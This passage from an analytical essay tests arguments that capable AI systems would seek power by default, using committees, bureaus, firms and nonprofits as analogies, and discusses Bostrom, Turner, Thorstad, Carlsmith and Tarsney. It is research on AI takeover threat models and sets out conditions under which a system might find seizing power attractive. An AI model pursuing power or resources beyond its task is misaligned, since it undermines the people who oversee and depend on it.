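According to an older family of arguments, called coherence arguments, any successful system must end up unified anyway. The port authority whose majority votes formed a cycle paid £30,000 to return to its original plan. Economists and philosophers call such a sequence of trades a money pump. Coherence arguments rely on money pumps to show that a system either acts as though it were maximizing a single numerical score, called a utility function, or wastes resources. If these arguments were right, competition would tend to leave only unified organizations, and the question of whether power requires unity would hardly arise.

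John Wentworth, in *Why Subagents?*, found a gap in this reasoning. The arguments often treat preferences as complete, meaning that for any two outcomes the system either prefers one or is indifferent between them. A committee whose members hold vetoes needn't be like that. Suppose a foundation has two trustees, Ann and Ben, and changes its plans only if both of them gain. They score three projects as follows:

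| Project | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Museum | 3 | 1 |
| Park | 1 | 2 |
| Larger park | 2 | 3 |

If the foundation has planned a museum, Ann vetoes a switch to either park. If it has planned the ordinary park, Ben vetoes a switch to the museum, but both trustees approve a switch to the larger park. The foundation is not indifferent between the museum and the ordinary park. If it were, it would give up a planned museum for any improved park, including the larger one. No single score for each project can describe this behaviour, because the foundation's choice depends on which project it has already planned.

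Nobody can use the foundation as a money pump, however. It makes a change only if both trustees' scores rise, so no series of changes can return it to its original plan with less money, which would leave both trustees worse off. According to the later post *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth started by asking what utility function the world's financial markets had. He concluded that a market of utility-maximizing traders can avoid exploitation without itself maximizing anything. He also argued that any system with incomplete preferences that nobody can exploit could be viewed as such a committee or market. This is more doubtful as a claim about what is inside the system, because a single person might also lack a preference due to missing information.

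A committee whose members have vetoes can avoid losses and still miss gains. Suppose one proposal would take 1 point from Ann and give Ben 5, and another would take 1 from Ben and give Ann 5. The trustees will reject both if they vote on each separately, but if they accept them together, each gains 4 points. A foundation that regularly makes such bargains will begin to look as though it has one set of priorities, so the prospect of these gains creates some pressure towards unity. This pressure is much weaker than the threat of bankruptcy, and an organization that ignores it could last for a long time.

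### Counted goals and likely goals

In the flood commission example, 18 of 24 is a count of possible settings, and it becomes a probability of 75 per cent only if all 24 are equally likely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their use of "most" has this limitation, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

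In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad says he thinks this limitation defeats the argument. He imagines that he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives another possible set of values, but that doesn't mean he could easily have had them. If he could also blackmail or murder her, most ways of reassigning the numbers would favour some crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one.

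This objection also applies to organizations, because founders choose purposes for a reason. A government that sets up a commission after a flood probably expects to close it one day. But people who want something done once can often hire a contractor instead of founding an organization, and people who found a university generally want it to last. The share of organizations whose purposes favour continuing could therefore be well below three quarters or well above it. For organizations, at least, researchers can examine the purposes founders have chosen.

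The count also depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. Thorstad illustrates this with his Dreamland Problem, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like counting sheep. If the network is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it and staying there. If that is right, Dreamland is an easy way to make the machine harmless. One could reply that a sensible agent would regard all the states in Dreamland as much the same, but that means giving up counting states as a guide to behaviour. The flood commission example has the same problem. If the commission could distribute its remaining money in five different ways on closing, only three of the eight outcomes would require it to continue. The figure would fall from 75 to 37.5 per cent, although the commission itself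 hadn't changed.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks what a rational agent would choose if its desires really were random. He finds that it would still lean towards certain choices, including those that leave less to chance and those that preserve its present desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds a tendency to keep options open, but argues that disempowering people might close options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Similarly, a manufacturer that bankrupts its suppliers may have trouble finding parts.

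### Useful and pursued

Thorstad also questions Bostrom's inference that agents are likely to pursue something because it would help them achieve their goals. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He also distinguishes pursuing some power, as people do when they ask for a pay rise, from pursuing enough to disempower humanity permanently.

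Joe Carlsmith, who has written at length about power-seeking AI, also came to think that some of his earlier work was too vague about this step. In the second essay of a series on the alignment problem, he considers an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal about $10 million. She thinks she has a 50 per cent chance of getting away with it, and she would have to live under a false identity afterwards. Suppose, for illustration, that she values her present life at 50, a rich life on the run at 80 and getting caught at 0, and that her dislike of lying and stealing subtracts 10 from the value of theft whether or not she is caught. Theft is then worth 0.5 × 80 − 10 = 30 to her, which is less than 50, so she stays honest however useful the money would be. If her chance of success were 90 per cent, theft would be worth 0.9 × 80 − 10 = 62, and she would steal.

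Carlsmith concludes that the case for expecting AI systems to seize power is simplest when a system could do so very easily and in many different ways. Such a system has little reason to worry about failure and can probably find a route that avoids whatever it dislikes doing. He finds the case much less clear when a system lacks that advantage. Organizations almost never have it. Many companies would benefit from owning their competitors' factories, but few try to seize them, and the police would soon intervene if one did.

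### Kinds of power that cannot be compared

The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence. He treats power as the range of probabilities an agent can give to different outcomes, and asks what an agent with random goals would choose. If one option allows everything another does and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If an option extends what the agent can do in every direction, as extra money might, the agent is certain to choose it. Tarsney quotes Gallow's complaint that some definitions of power make its usefulness true by definition and therefore uninteresting. He replies that his results also imply a willingness to take risks for power. He admits that real choices rarely fit the conditions, because most give up some possibilities to gain others.

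He also proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will do. Imagine four possible outcomes. One position lets an agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. The better choice depends on what the agent wants:

| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
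|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is content with nearly any outcome mostly wants the power to prevent the few it dislikes, while an agent that is hard to please wants the power to bring about the few it likes. Organizations differ in the same way. A food safety agency may care mostly about the authority to ban products, while a research council that hopes for one great discovery would prefer a larger grant budget. Which of them is more powerful depends on which kind of power counts. The managers of a divided company may disagree about which kind it needs.

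Tarsney makes an exception for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, since being able to bring about almost any outcome is attractive whatever the agent wants. In a world of many rivals, where pursuing power is risky and takes substantial resources, he expects instrumental convergence to predict much less. He compares that world to the present human one, in which organizations operate. Their record is therefore a poor guide to what a system with near-absolute power within reach would do.

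His proofs assume an agent that maximizes expected utility, so they don't directly cover a divided committee. He doubts that sure-loss arguments can justify this assumption for every capable agent. But the result about power that grows in every direction can be extended to a foundation like Ann and Ben's. If each trustee would certainly accept the extra power when acting alone, and each expects to have enough say in how the foundation uses it, neither has a reason to veto it. If Ann thinks Ben will spend the new money on parks, she may well vote against taking it.

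## How factions with different aims come to agree on growth

The prospect of extra money can unite the factions within a large organization. A hospital's surgeons and psychiatrists may disagree about nearly every purchase and still agree that the hospital needs a bigger budget. If so, the reasoning behind instrumental convergence applies to each faction separately, and the organization seeks resources because its factions do, even though they share no final goal.

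This explanation of why organizations gather power is the closest to Bostrom's thesis, because the surgeons want money for surgery and needn't enjoy having it. But it works only under certain conditions, which many real organizations don't meet.

### Side payments, vote trading and slack

Cyert and March described the firm as a coalition that never stops bargaining. They argued that side payments, which are whatever members receive for going along with decisions they don't much like, help hold it together. A side payment can be a salary, a dividend or a promise about policy. Promises about policy easily conflict, since a company can't assure its engineers that it will keep the laboratory and assure its shareholders that it will sell it. Promises of money conflict only when the money runs out, so a manager with a growing budget can keep more of them.

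Members can also trade votes. Suppose a council represents three districts, North, South and West. A bridge in North would be worth 8 to North and nothing to the others, and its cost of 9 would fall equally on all three. North would gain 8 − 3 = 5 and the others would lose 3 each, so the council would reject the bridge by two votes to one. It would reject a similar bridge in South for the same reason. But if North and South agree to vote for both bridges, each gains 8 − 6 = 2, while West loses 6. The council then spends 18 on bridges worth 16. The economist Gordon Tullock described this pattern in 1959 with the example of farmers who trade votes on repairs to each other's roads and end up spending too much on them.

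Vote trading among legislators raises spending when a project such as a bridge helps one district but all districts share the cost. It can also prevent cuts. If closing a clinic would hurt one district badly and save the others only a little, legislators whose districts have clinics have good reason to defend each other's.

Cyert and March define organizational slack as the difference between an organization's resources and the payments needed to keep its coalition of members together. Suzuki, who studies how slack affects innovation, considers this the most neutral definition available. If a firm takes in 100 and its members would all stay for a total of 92, its slack is 8. In practice, the 8 goes to generous wages, or to departments that grow without anyone checking whether the extra spending pays for itself.

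If income falls to 95, this firm can cut 5 without losing anyone, but if it falls to 90, somebody has to accept less than their minimum or leave. Slack helps people avoid that conflict, so even those who agree on nothing else have a common interest in it. This gives them a reason to want some slack, but not to grow without limit. In Cyert and March's account, managers put much less effort into finding improvements once they have met their minimum targets.

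### Three departments and one budget

A hypothetical museum has three departments, Conservation, Exhibitions and Teaching, which split a budget of 90 equally. It also has an empty wing, which the conservators want for a laboratory, the curators for a gallery and the teachers for classrooms. Each department would rather leave the wing empty than help pay to run another's project, so every proposal loses by two votes to one. This dispute alone would suggest that the museum cannot pursue any goal.

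The director then suggests asking the city for a budget of 120, still split equally. Each department would get 40 instead of 30, and all three vote in favour, though none has changed its mind about the wing.

| Budget | Conservation | Exhibitions | Teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90, in equal shares | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 120, in equal shares | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 120, mostly for Exhibitions | 25 | 70 | 25 |
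| 150, mostly for Exhibitions | 35 | 80 | 35 |

The agreement depends on how the museum divides the money. If a budget of 120 would give Exhibitions 70, the other two departments would each lose 5 and vote against it.

With a budget of 150, every department would receive more than it does now. But suppose that votes are proportional to budgets. With 80 out of 150, Exhibitions would have a majority on its own. It could take the wing, and the next year take 20 from each of the other departments. Conservation would then receive 35 + 15 = 50 over two years, compared with 60 if the museum never grew. Conservation and Teaching should therefore refuse the larger budget unless they trust a guarantee that their shares will last. The US Air Force may have resented its smaller share of Kennedy's first budget for a similar reason.

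The example also leaves out the cost of applying for the grant. If the application took 12 worth of each department's staff time, no department would support it, since each would gain only 10 from the grant of 120.

Factions can share money more easily than authority. If the city offered the museum the right to license tour guides, the teachers might find a use for it, but the conservators would gain nothing from a one-third share of that right. I expect divided organizations to agree on bigger budgets more readily than on wider legal powers, though a department that gains authority can sometimes buy the other departments' support with money.

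### Control over what an organization depends on

Whoever supplies an organization with money can attach demands to the money. Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik built resource dependence theory on this fact in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). They took their idea of power from the sociologist Richard Emerson, who held that A has power over B to the extent that A controls something B values and can't get elsewhere. *Resource Dependence Theory* (Davis and Cobb, 2009) gives the example of General Motors and Fisher Body. General Motors could not easily buy car bodies in large numbers from anyone else, and Fisher Body sold most of its output to General Motors, so each company had power over the other.

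Pfeffer and Salancik expect the people who run an organization to protect its survival and its freedom of action. The least binding way to do this is to keep several suppliers. Managers can also join a trade association, start a joint venture, offer an outsider a seat on the board or, as a last resort, buy the company they depend on. Pfeffer and Salancik write that growth also aids survival "by providing a cushion, or slack, against organizational failure" (quoted in the textbook chapter *How Do Organizations Manage Their Relations with Other Organizations*).

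Independence, like money, is useful to people with different aims. Suppose the museum gets 80 of its 90 from the city, and city officials threaten to withdraw the grant unless the museum shows more local history. If all three departments dislike the demand, all three have a reason to look for a second donor. But a faction with a powerful ally outside the organization can lose from the organization's independence. If the officials want more school visits instead, the teachers may be happy for the museum to depend on the city.

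The evidence for the theory is mixed. Pfeffer and Salancik found more mergers between industries that traded heavily with each other, as one would expect if companies buy what they depend on. Sydney Finkelstein later repeated the analysis for 51 manufacturing industries between 1947 and 1982. He found a stronger effect in the later years, but a weaker one when he defined industries more narrowly.

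These patterns among industries may not hold for individual firms. Davis and Cobb point out that Pfeffer and Salancik also reported directors sitting on the boards of competing companies, which American law has banned since 1914. The industry categories were so broad that "chemicals" included both Merck, which makes drugs, and Sherwin-Williams, which makes paint. Tiziana Casciaro and Mikołaj Piskorski separated mutual dependence from unequal power and found that the first encouraged mergers while the second discouraged them. They argue that the stronger company doesn't want to give up its advantage. Exhibitions is in the same position in the museum example.

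The conglomerates of the 1960s seem to fit the theory very well, but their growth has other possible explanations. ITT, originally a telephone company, made hundreds of acquisitions, including Sheraton hotels, Avis car rental and the maker of Wonder Bread. Davis and Cobb think that power explains this collection better than efficiency does. But the law restricted mergers between competitors, which left diversification as one of the few ways for a large company to expand. Davis and Cobb also mention managers' self-aggrandizement, and an executive's desire for an empire is a different motive from departments' shared need for money. Size also did not protect these companies for long. Takeovers and break-ups during the 1980s affected nearly a third of the 500 largest American firms.

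### The polio foundation after the vaccine

The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, which President Franklin Roosevelt created in 1938 to fight polio, became the textbook case of goal succession. On 12 April 1955, researchers announced that the vaccine Jonas Salk had developed with the foundation's funding was safe and effective. The sociologist David Sills studied the foundation's volunteers in *The Volunteers* (1957), and e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* sums up the problem as what happens to volunteers' energy once they have done their job. Many volunteers had joined out of a general sense of civic duty, so the end of polio didn't remove their reason for volunteering.

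The foundation's leaders had started looking for a new purpose years earlier. *Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock, 2008) draws on the foundation's archives to describe the search. In 1951 its president, Basil O'Connor, compared himself to the head of General Motors learning that his car would soon be obsolete. Melvin Glasser, whom O'Connor hired to think about the foundation's future, commissioned surveys of the public and of volunteers, then drew up 28 criteria for a new programme. One essential criterion was that the health problem should threaten people in every region and class, because the foundation raised its money through millions of small gifts. So the planners chose a purpose partly to suit the fundraising. They rejected geriatrics partly because O'Connor thought it would bore the local chapters.

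In 1958 O'Connor announced that the foundation would take on arthritis and birth defects and become a "flexible force" against disease. Donations had started falling after the vaccine and kept falling until 1965. They didn't return to their 1954 peak of $64 million until the 1980s, even without adjusting for inflation. By 1959 the chapters in half the states were insolvent. The foundation survived, but it hardly accumulated power in its first decade with a new purpose.

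O'Connor defended the change by arguing that closing the foundation would waste its experience, talent and community ties. His argument is very close to instrumental convergence, since those assets would help with many different diseases. But a president who only wanted to keep his post could have said the same thing. Baghdady and Maddock call O'Connor autocratic, and he and three colleagues settled the programme at a meeting in the Bahamas. The case is therefore better evidence that an organization can outlive its goal than evidence that quarrelling factions agree on growth.

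Members of the Arthritis and Rheumatism Foundation refused a chance to grow. Its national officers agreed to merge with the polio foundation, but its chapters voted the merger down, citing differences in structure and methods. They may also have feared becoming a minor department of a much bigger body, though that is a guess. O'Connor took the polio foundation into arthritis anyway, then handed the field over to a strengthened rival in 1964. The episode gives some support to the advice in the Drucker Institute's *Joe's Journal* that managers should disband an organization once it has fulfilled its mission and leave new work to institutions that are better at it.

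Robert Merton's *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940) describes a different way that organizations lose sight of their purpose. Officials learn to follow rules because rules usually serve the organization's aims. Training and discipline then attach officials to the rules so strongly that they apply them even when this defeats those aims. Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian-born pilot who flew the explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole. Officials denied Balchen American citizenship because Byrd's expedition had interrupted his five years of continuous residence.

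Merton's account could explain why a ministry keeps demanding a larger budget after everyone has forgotten what the money was for. But that would no longer be instrumental convergence, because the money would have become an end in itself. Attachment to rules also does not favour growth in particular, since an official who follows every rule will close a commission on the day its charter requires.

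### Organizations that chose to close

Freedom to Marry campaigned for same-sex marriage in the United States, which the Supreme Court legalised nationwide in June 2015. The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2015) reported that by October the group had closed its Washington office and switched off the "donate" button on its website. Dallas Voice gave its last day of business as 29 February 2016. The American Foundation for Equal Rights, which had fought for marriage equality in court, also closed and urged its supporters to donate to the Human Rights Campaign, according to The Advocate (2015). In Minnesota, Project 515 had already shut down after winning its campaign for same-sex marriage in the state (MPR News, *Project 515 ends after same-sex marriage battle won*, 2014).

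Religion Clause's *Marriage Equality Group Will Celebrate Victory By Going Out of Business* (2015) calls Freedom to Marry's closure a rare step and refers to a newspaper report's impression, not based on a count, that many other nonprofits find a new cause. Clear cases of goal succession may also be rare, since most organizations never achieve their original goals. Reason's *Gay Marriage Activist Group to Celebrate Victory by Shutting Down Forever* says that the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Campaign were turning to issues such as discrimination in jobs and housing, but adds that they had always worked on these, so their contrast with Freedom to Marry is less clear than it looks.

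Other gay-rights groups wanted to hire Freedom to Marry's staff, so those who cared about further reforms could pursue them elsewhere. The argument from shared resources is therefore incomplete, because members have a reason to preserve an organization only if it serves their aims better than the alternatives do. A campaigner who can move to a similar group loses little when the old one closes, but the museum's conservators might have nowhere else to take their paintings.

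The Atlantic Philanthropies closed for another reason. In 2002 its founder, the duty-free retailer Chuck Feeney, committed it to spending all its money and closing by 2020 (Carleton University, 2021). It gave away more than $8 billion and closed on schedule. Feeney saw little reason to delay giving when worthwhile causes needed support now. A foundation that earns 5 per cent a year would have about twice as much to give after 14 years, but it should still spend today if each dollar does more than twice as much good now as it would then. Money is useful for many goals mainly because it can be spent, and spending it leaves the foundation with less power.

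An organization may close more easily when its members agree on its purpose, because they can tell when they have achieved it. At the museum, even when the teachers have all the classrooms they want, the conservators will still have paintings to clean and will vote to keep the museum open. Disagreement could therefore make the organization more likely to last, as with the flood commission. But agreement does not guarantee closure, since the polio foundation had one clear purpose and a dominant leader and still carried on.

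### How far this supports the tendency claim

The museum's departments agree on a larger budget even though none of them wants power for its own sake. The same process could in principle occur in organizations with very different aims, so it supports a conditional version of the tendency claim. Factions will tend to seek more of a resource when all of them can use it, each expects to keep a reasonable share, and the benefits of getting it outweigh the drawbacks for them. Annual budgets funded by outsiders probably meet these conditions quite often. Mergers and new legal powers meet them less often because they are more likely to change who is in charge.

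Nobody in this literature has counted how many organizations meet the conditions. The polio foundation and Freedom to Marry are famous because people found them remarkable, and the studies of mergers cover large companies whose executives had their own reasons to expand.

An organization that wants a larger budget may not get one. If ten agencies with budgets of 90 each ask for 120, the treasury would need 1,200 instead of 900 to fund them all, and it may well refuse most of them. Agreement among factions explains why so many organizations ask for more, but it explains much less about which of them become powerful.

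## Members who gain when their organization grows

The surgeons and psychiatrists who agree to ask for a bigger hospital budget may want the money for their patients. But a bigger hospital also has more senior posts, pays its directors better, and is more prestigious to run. People who gain from growth will favour it even if it does little for the organization's purpose. Several well-known theories assume that this personal motive dominates. If they are right, organizations are weaker evidence for instrumental convergence.

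### Niskanen's bureau

The economist William Niskanen (1968), in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, proposed that officials try to maximize their bureau's total budget. He listed seven things an official might want, including salary, reputation, power and an easily managed office, and argued that a larger budget brings more of each. He thought this assumption would apply even to officials who care little about pay and mainly want to make changes in the public interest.

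He also assumes that a bureau offers the legislature a year's work for a year's budget, and that the legislature must take all of it or none. The bureau can therefore ask for as much as the year's work is worth to the legislature. A baker who sells loaves one at a time can't do this, because a customer can stop when another loaf isn't worth the price.

Suppose that Q units of output, such as bridge inspections, are worth aQ − bQ² to the legislature and cost cQ + dQ² to produce. Each extra inspection is worth a little less than the one before and costs a little more. An efficient bureau would stop when an extra inspection is worth exactly what it costs, which happens when a − 2bQ = c + 2dQ, or

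Q = (a − c) / 2(b + d).

A bureau that wants the largest budget keeps going. It expands until the budget aQ − bQ² stops rising, at Q = a/2b, or until the budget no longer covers the costs, whichever comes first. The budget only just covers the costs when aQ − bQ² = cQ + dQ², or

Q = (a − c) / (b + d).

The bureau produces twice the efficient output. With a = 100, b = 1, c = 20 and d = 1, the efficient output is 80/4 = 20 and the bureau's output is 80/2 = 40. An output of 50 would bring a slightly larger budget, but that budget wouldn't cover the cost of the work.

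| Output | Worth to the legislature | Cost | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,600 | 800 | 800 |
| 40 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 3,500 | −1,000 |

At an output of 40 inspections, all the money is spent on inspecting, so an auditor looking for waste would find none. But the last 20 cost 1,600 and are worth only 800.

The output doubles only if the value and cost of an extra unit change at a steady rate and the bureau runs out of money before extra units stop having value. If d were 0, the efficient output would be 40, and the budget would peak at an output of 50, where costs are 1,000. The bureau would then produce a quarter more than the efficient output and have 1,500 to waste. In Niskanen's numerical example, the bureau produces about 167 units and a competitive industry produces 100. The bureau's output is less than double there because part of its rising cost is higher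 prices, which are a gain to its suppliers.

The legislature must also be unaware of the true costs. The economist David Friedman explains in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets* that the bureau in this model exaggerates the cost of every smaller output, so the legislature never sees a cheaper option. The legislature's inability to bargain matters too. When Miller and Moe let the two sides bargain in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, they found that bureaus seeking the largest budget need not produce too much. In their model, the growth of government depends mainly on the legislature.

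Niskanen later changed the objective. He suggested that officials care about their discretionary budget, the money left after they have paid for the output. In the table, that remainder is largest at the efficient output of 20, where the bureau would charge 1,600 and keep 800. Its head arguably has more power with 800 to spend freely than with 2,400 already committed to inspections. So even within Niskanen's framework, officials who want power need not want the biggest possible bureau.

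### What officials seem to want

Niskanen suggested testing his model by comparing public bureaus with private firms that do similar work, such as hospitals or refuse collectors, but warned that this would be difficult. Dolan (2002), in *The budget-minimizing bureaucrat?*, compared the views of senior executives in the US government with those of the public, and found that the executives favoured less spending in most areas. This counts against Niskanen's assumption about officials' motives, although an official may want a smaller government and a bigger agency of her own. The economists Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap reported in 1989 that the growth of a federal agency added very little to its employees' salaries. Higher pay is therefore a poor explanation for any desire to expand, at least in the American civil service.

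The political scientist Patrick Dunleavy argued in 1991 that senior officials care most about the kind of work they do. They would rather advise ministers from a small office near the centre of power than run a large service that pays benefits or issues licences, which they find tedious and risky. Such officials will give away most of their budget if the dull work goes with it. Dunleavy called this bureau-shaping. He also pointed out that an official who wants a better job will usually find it easier to look for one elsewhere than to enlarge her own office.

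From 1988 the British government moved much of its routine work into semi-separate bodies called Next Steps agencies, which seemed to be what officials would want under Dunleavy's bureau-shaping theory. Marsh, Smith and Richards (2000), in *Bureaucrats, Politicians and Reform in Whitehall*, tested the theory against interviews with 77 serving and retired senior civil servants. They concluded that politicians had been the main force behind the agencies, that some officials enjoyed management, and that senior officials ended up doing more of it. They still considered the theory a significant advance on the idea that officials maximize their budgets.

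Many economists distrust interviews of this kind. Milton Friedman once compared asking businessmen to explain their decisions with asking octogenarians to account for their long lives. *Analysing Bureau-Shaping Models* (2004) responded to the interview study in the same journal. Dunleavy's theory did better in a study of English local government. *When do bureaucrats prefer strong political principals?* examined a reform meant to strengthen leading local politicians. It found that officials were the reform's keenest supporters, and it found support for bureau-shaping as an explanation.

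The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that agency heads usually value autonomy above money. They want a task that no rival agency shares and the freedom to do it their own way. J. Edgar Hoover, who ran the FBI for almost half a century, long resisted taking over the job of enforcing drug laws. The work would have justified a larger budget, but it could also have corrupted his agents and damaged the bureau's reputation. Law & Liberty notes that Wilson's officials care about budgets but don't simply maximize them. Reason's *Getting Down to Details* complains that Wilson offers almost as many explanations as facts. This is a fair criticism, because a theory with so many explanations is hard to test.

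Autonomy is a kind of power, since an agency that outsiders leave alone can do more with the money it has. Wilson's account therefore contradicts Niskanen's but is consistent with the idea that agencies seek power. But an agency that guards its autonomy will turn down some new tasks, and the officials Dunleavy describes give away old ones, so neither tries to expand whenever it can.

### Companies with cash to spare

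In *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986), the financial economist Michael Jensen made a similar argument about large companies, whose managers mostly spend other people's money. Growth gives managers more resources to control, and their pay tends to rise with sales. Companies also often reward middle managers with promotions, so they need a steady supply of new posts.

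Managers can act on these incentives most easily when the company has free cash flow, which Jensen defines as cash beyond what it needs to fund every worthwhile project. Suppose a company has 100 in cash and its worthwhile projects cost 60. The shareholders, who could earn 10 per cent elsewhere, would like the other 40 back. If the managers instead spend it on a business that returns 4 per cent a year for ever, the company grows, but the shareholders lose 24, because an income of 1.6 a year is worth only 1.6/0.10 = 16.

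Jensen's main example is the oil industry after 1973. The price of crude rose tenfold within a few years, which made the companies rich, but consumption then fell and left them with too many wells and refineries. Jensen thought the industry should have shrunk. The companies kept exploring, even though what they found was worth an estimated 60 to 90 cents for each dollar they spent. They also bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil acquired a retailer, and Exxon acquired a maker of office equipment.

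Jensen favoured debt as the remedy. A company that owes its lenders a fixed sum each year can't spend that money on acquisitions, and if it doesn't pay, the lenders can take it to court.

Jensen also cites a study in which Gordon Donaldson found that the managers of 12 large American companies were maximizing "corporate wealth", meaning all the purchasing power available to management for its strategic plans. Corporate wealth is very close to the kind of power Bostrom's agents would want, because purchasing power is useful for almost any strategy. The managers may have wanted it for their plans or for themselves.

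To see what managers do with spare money, Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1994), in *What do firms do with cash windfalls?*, studied companies that had won large sums in lawsuits about past events, such as a dispute over a product they no longer made. Winning made these companies richer but gave them no new reason to invest. Of the 110 companies initially considered, 11 met all the conditions. The stock market valued most of them at well below the book value of their assets, which suggests that expanding was a bad idea.

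The median company spent about as much on acquisitions as it had won in its lawsuit, and didn't raise its dividend. A former maker of telephone equipment bought oil wells and a debt-collection business. A uranium company went into pilot training. Blanchard and his co-authors concluded that managers try to keep their firms alive and independent, with themselves in charge. The sample was small and unusual, with only eleven companies, many of them failing, but the result fits Jensen's argument well.

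The empire-building account fits larger samples less well. In *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan studied the effects of laws that made hostile takeovers harder in some American states. Protected companies closed fewer old plants but also opened fewer new ones, while wages rose and productivity fell. If managers wanted to build empires and only the fear of a takeover stopped them, these companies should have built more. Bertrand and Mullainathan suggest that many managers would rather have a quiet life than an empire.

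*Empire-Builders and Shirkers* examines the same question using managers' pay. If managers enjoy expansion for its own sake, they should invest less when their pay depends more on the company's performance, because they then bear more of the cost of bad projects. If they find new projects a nuisance, the same incentives should lead them to invest more. The study found that investment rises with these incentives, which suggests that reluctance to take on projects is the more common problem.

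Acquisitions are also weaker evidence of empire-building than they look. In *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, Stulz (2025) accepts that some buyers destroy a great deal of their shareholders' wealth, but says that buyer and target together usually gain. According to Chicago Booth's *Building an Empire*, higher pay was not necessarily the main reward for executives who made acquisitions. Christopher Avery, Judith Chevalier and Scott Schaefer found that these executives were more likely to gain seats on other companies' boards.

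Managers in a large company may be more likely to want more money than to want to build empires. *Opening the Black Box* examined the budgets of one multinational conglomerate and found that the managers of all its business units systematically over-budgeted for capital spending. When unexpected cash arrived, the more powerful and better connected managers got larger shares of it and raised their investment by about 40 per cent more than their weaker colleagues. The findings don't show whether the managers wanted the money for their units or their careers, but they do show that managers throughout a company can habitually ask for more even though only some units grow much.

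### Owners who want to stay small

Most companies are much smaller than Exxon. In 2007 about 90 per cent of the six million American firms with paid employees had fewer than 20. *What Do Small Businesses Do?* (Hurst and Pugsley, 2011) uses a survey that asked 1,214 people starting a business to choose between two descriptions of their hopes for it. Only 24.3 per cent wanted the firm to be "as large as possible". The rest wanted a size they could manage themselves or with a few key employees. The median founder expected to employ four people after five years.

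More than half of the founders gave reasons other than money for starting, such as being their own boss or choosing their own hours. Growth could take away those benefits, since a plumber with 50 employees spends the day on payroll and complaints. These owners value independence, as Wilson's agency heads do, and they get it by staying small.

This is the best evidence here about a population not selected for success, and it counts against a broad tendency claim. If each organization counts once, most firms don't want to grow, let alone succeed at it. Firms with fewer than 20 employees account for only about a fifth of employment, which is a good reason to study big companies, but the tendency claim also covers small businesses such as plumbers and hairdressers. The survey leaves out firms whose aims changed later. Among the 162 founders whose businesses were still earning money four years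 on, 28.3 per cent had originally wanted to be as large as possible, only slightly more than in the full group.

### Michels and the leaders who could not go back

In *Political Parties* (1911), the sociologist Robert Michels argued that every large organization ends up under the control of a few leaders, which he called the "iron law of oligarchy". He based this on his study of socialist parties and trade unions, above all the German Social Democratic Party. He chose socialists because they believed in democracy and so seemed likely to practise it.

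He argues that a hundred thousand members can't meet to settle every question, so they elect delegates and hire full-time officials. The officials learn how to negotiate, write the party newspaper and control the funds. Ordinary members are busy and often grateful, and soon nobody else knows enough to replace the officials.

The leaders' interests then change. A metalworker who has spent ten years as a party secretary or editor has lost touch with his trade and would dread returning to it. He depends on the organization, so he avoids anything that might provoke the government into dissolving it. The German socialists had reason to fear this, because their organizations had been illegal from 1878 to 1890. Michels concluded that the party had turned from a means into an end, collecting members and money for a revolution that its leaders no longer wanted to risk.

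In *Union Democracy* (1956), Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman described an exception to Michels's iron law of oligarchy, an American printers' union in which two internal parties regularly voted each other out of office. Printers were well paid and liked their work, so a defeated president could go back to it without much hardship. The case supports Michels's account of motives, since leaders cling to office less when they have less to lose, but it refutes his claim that oligarchy is inevitable.

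Michels explains caution and survival better than growth. A leader who fears losing his post may build up the strike fund, but he may just as easily reject a merger that would make him someone's deputy. If a few leaders do control a party, then the party, like a company under its founder's command, is a poor example of power-seeking without a unified agent.

### Whether the drive is only human

Officials who want prestige, managers who want promotion and party secretaries who dread manual work all have recognizably human motives. A sceptic can therefore argue that organizations grow because ambitious people use them to get what they want. On this view, the history of ministries and companies is evidence only about the people in them, not about a system with no human members, so the comparison with AI fails.

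The claim that power-seeking can occur without a single mind holds up fairly well against this objection. In Jensen's account, each middle manager at an oil company wants a promotion, and the company expands to supply the posts, even if none of them wants a bigger company. So an organization can accumulate resources that nobody in it was trying to accumulate on its behalf. But its members must still want something that growth provides, and in every case so far those members have been people.

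A defender of the broader comparison could argue that personal ambition is not always the motive. Niskanen's public-spirited official wants a larger budget because it would let her do more good, much as Omohundro's chess robot would acquire more hardware to play better chess. The argument about AI depends on this process of seeking resources as a means to another goal. But there is little evidence of how much organizational growth it explains, because officials submit the same budget requests whether they want status or want to do more good.

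One of Niskanen's own proposals offers a way to distinguish devotion from self-interest. He suggested paying the top 5 per cent of a bureau's staff less as its budget rises for a given set of outputs. If an agency adopted a rule like this and its director kept asking for more money to do more work, devotion would be the better explanation. Johnson and Libecap's finding about salaries weakly supports devotion, though prestige remains a possible motive.

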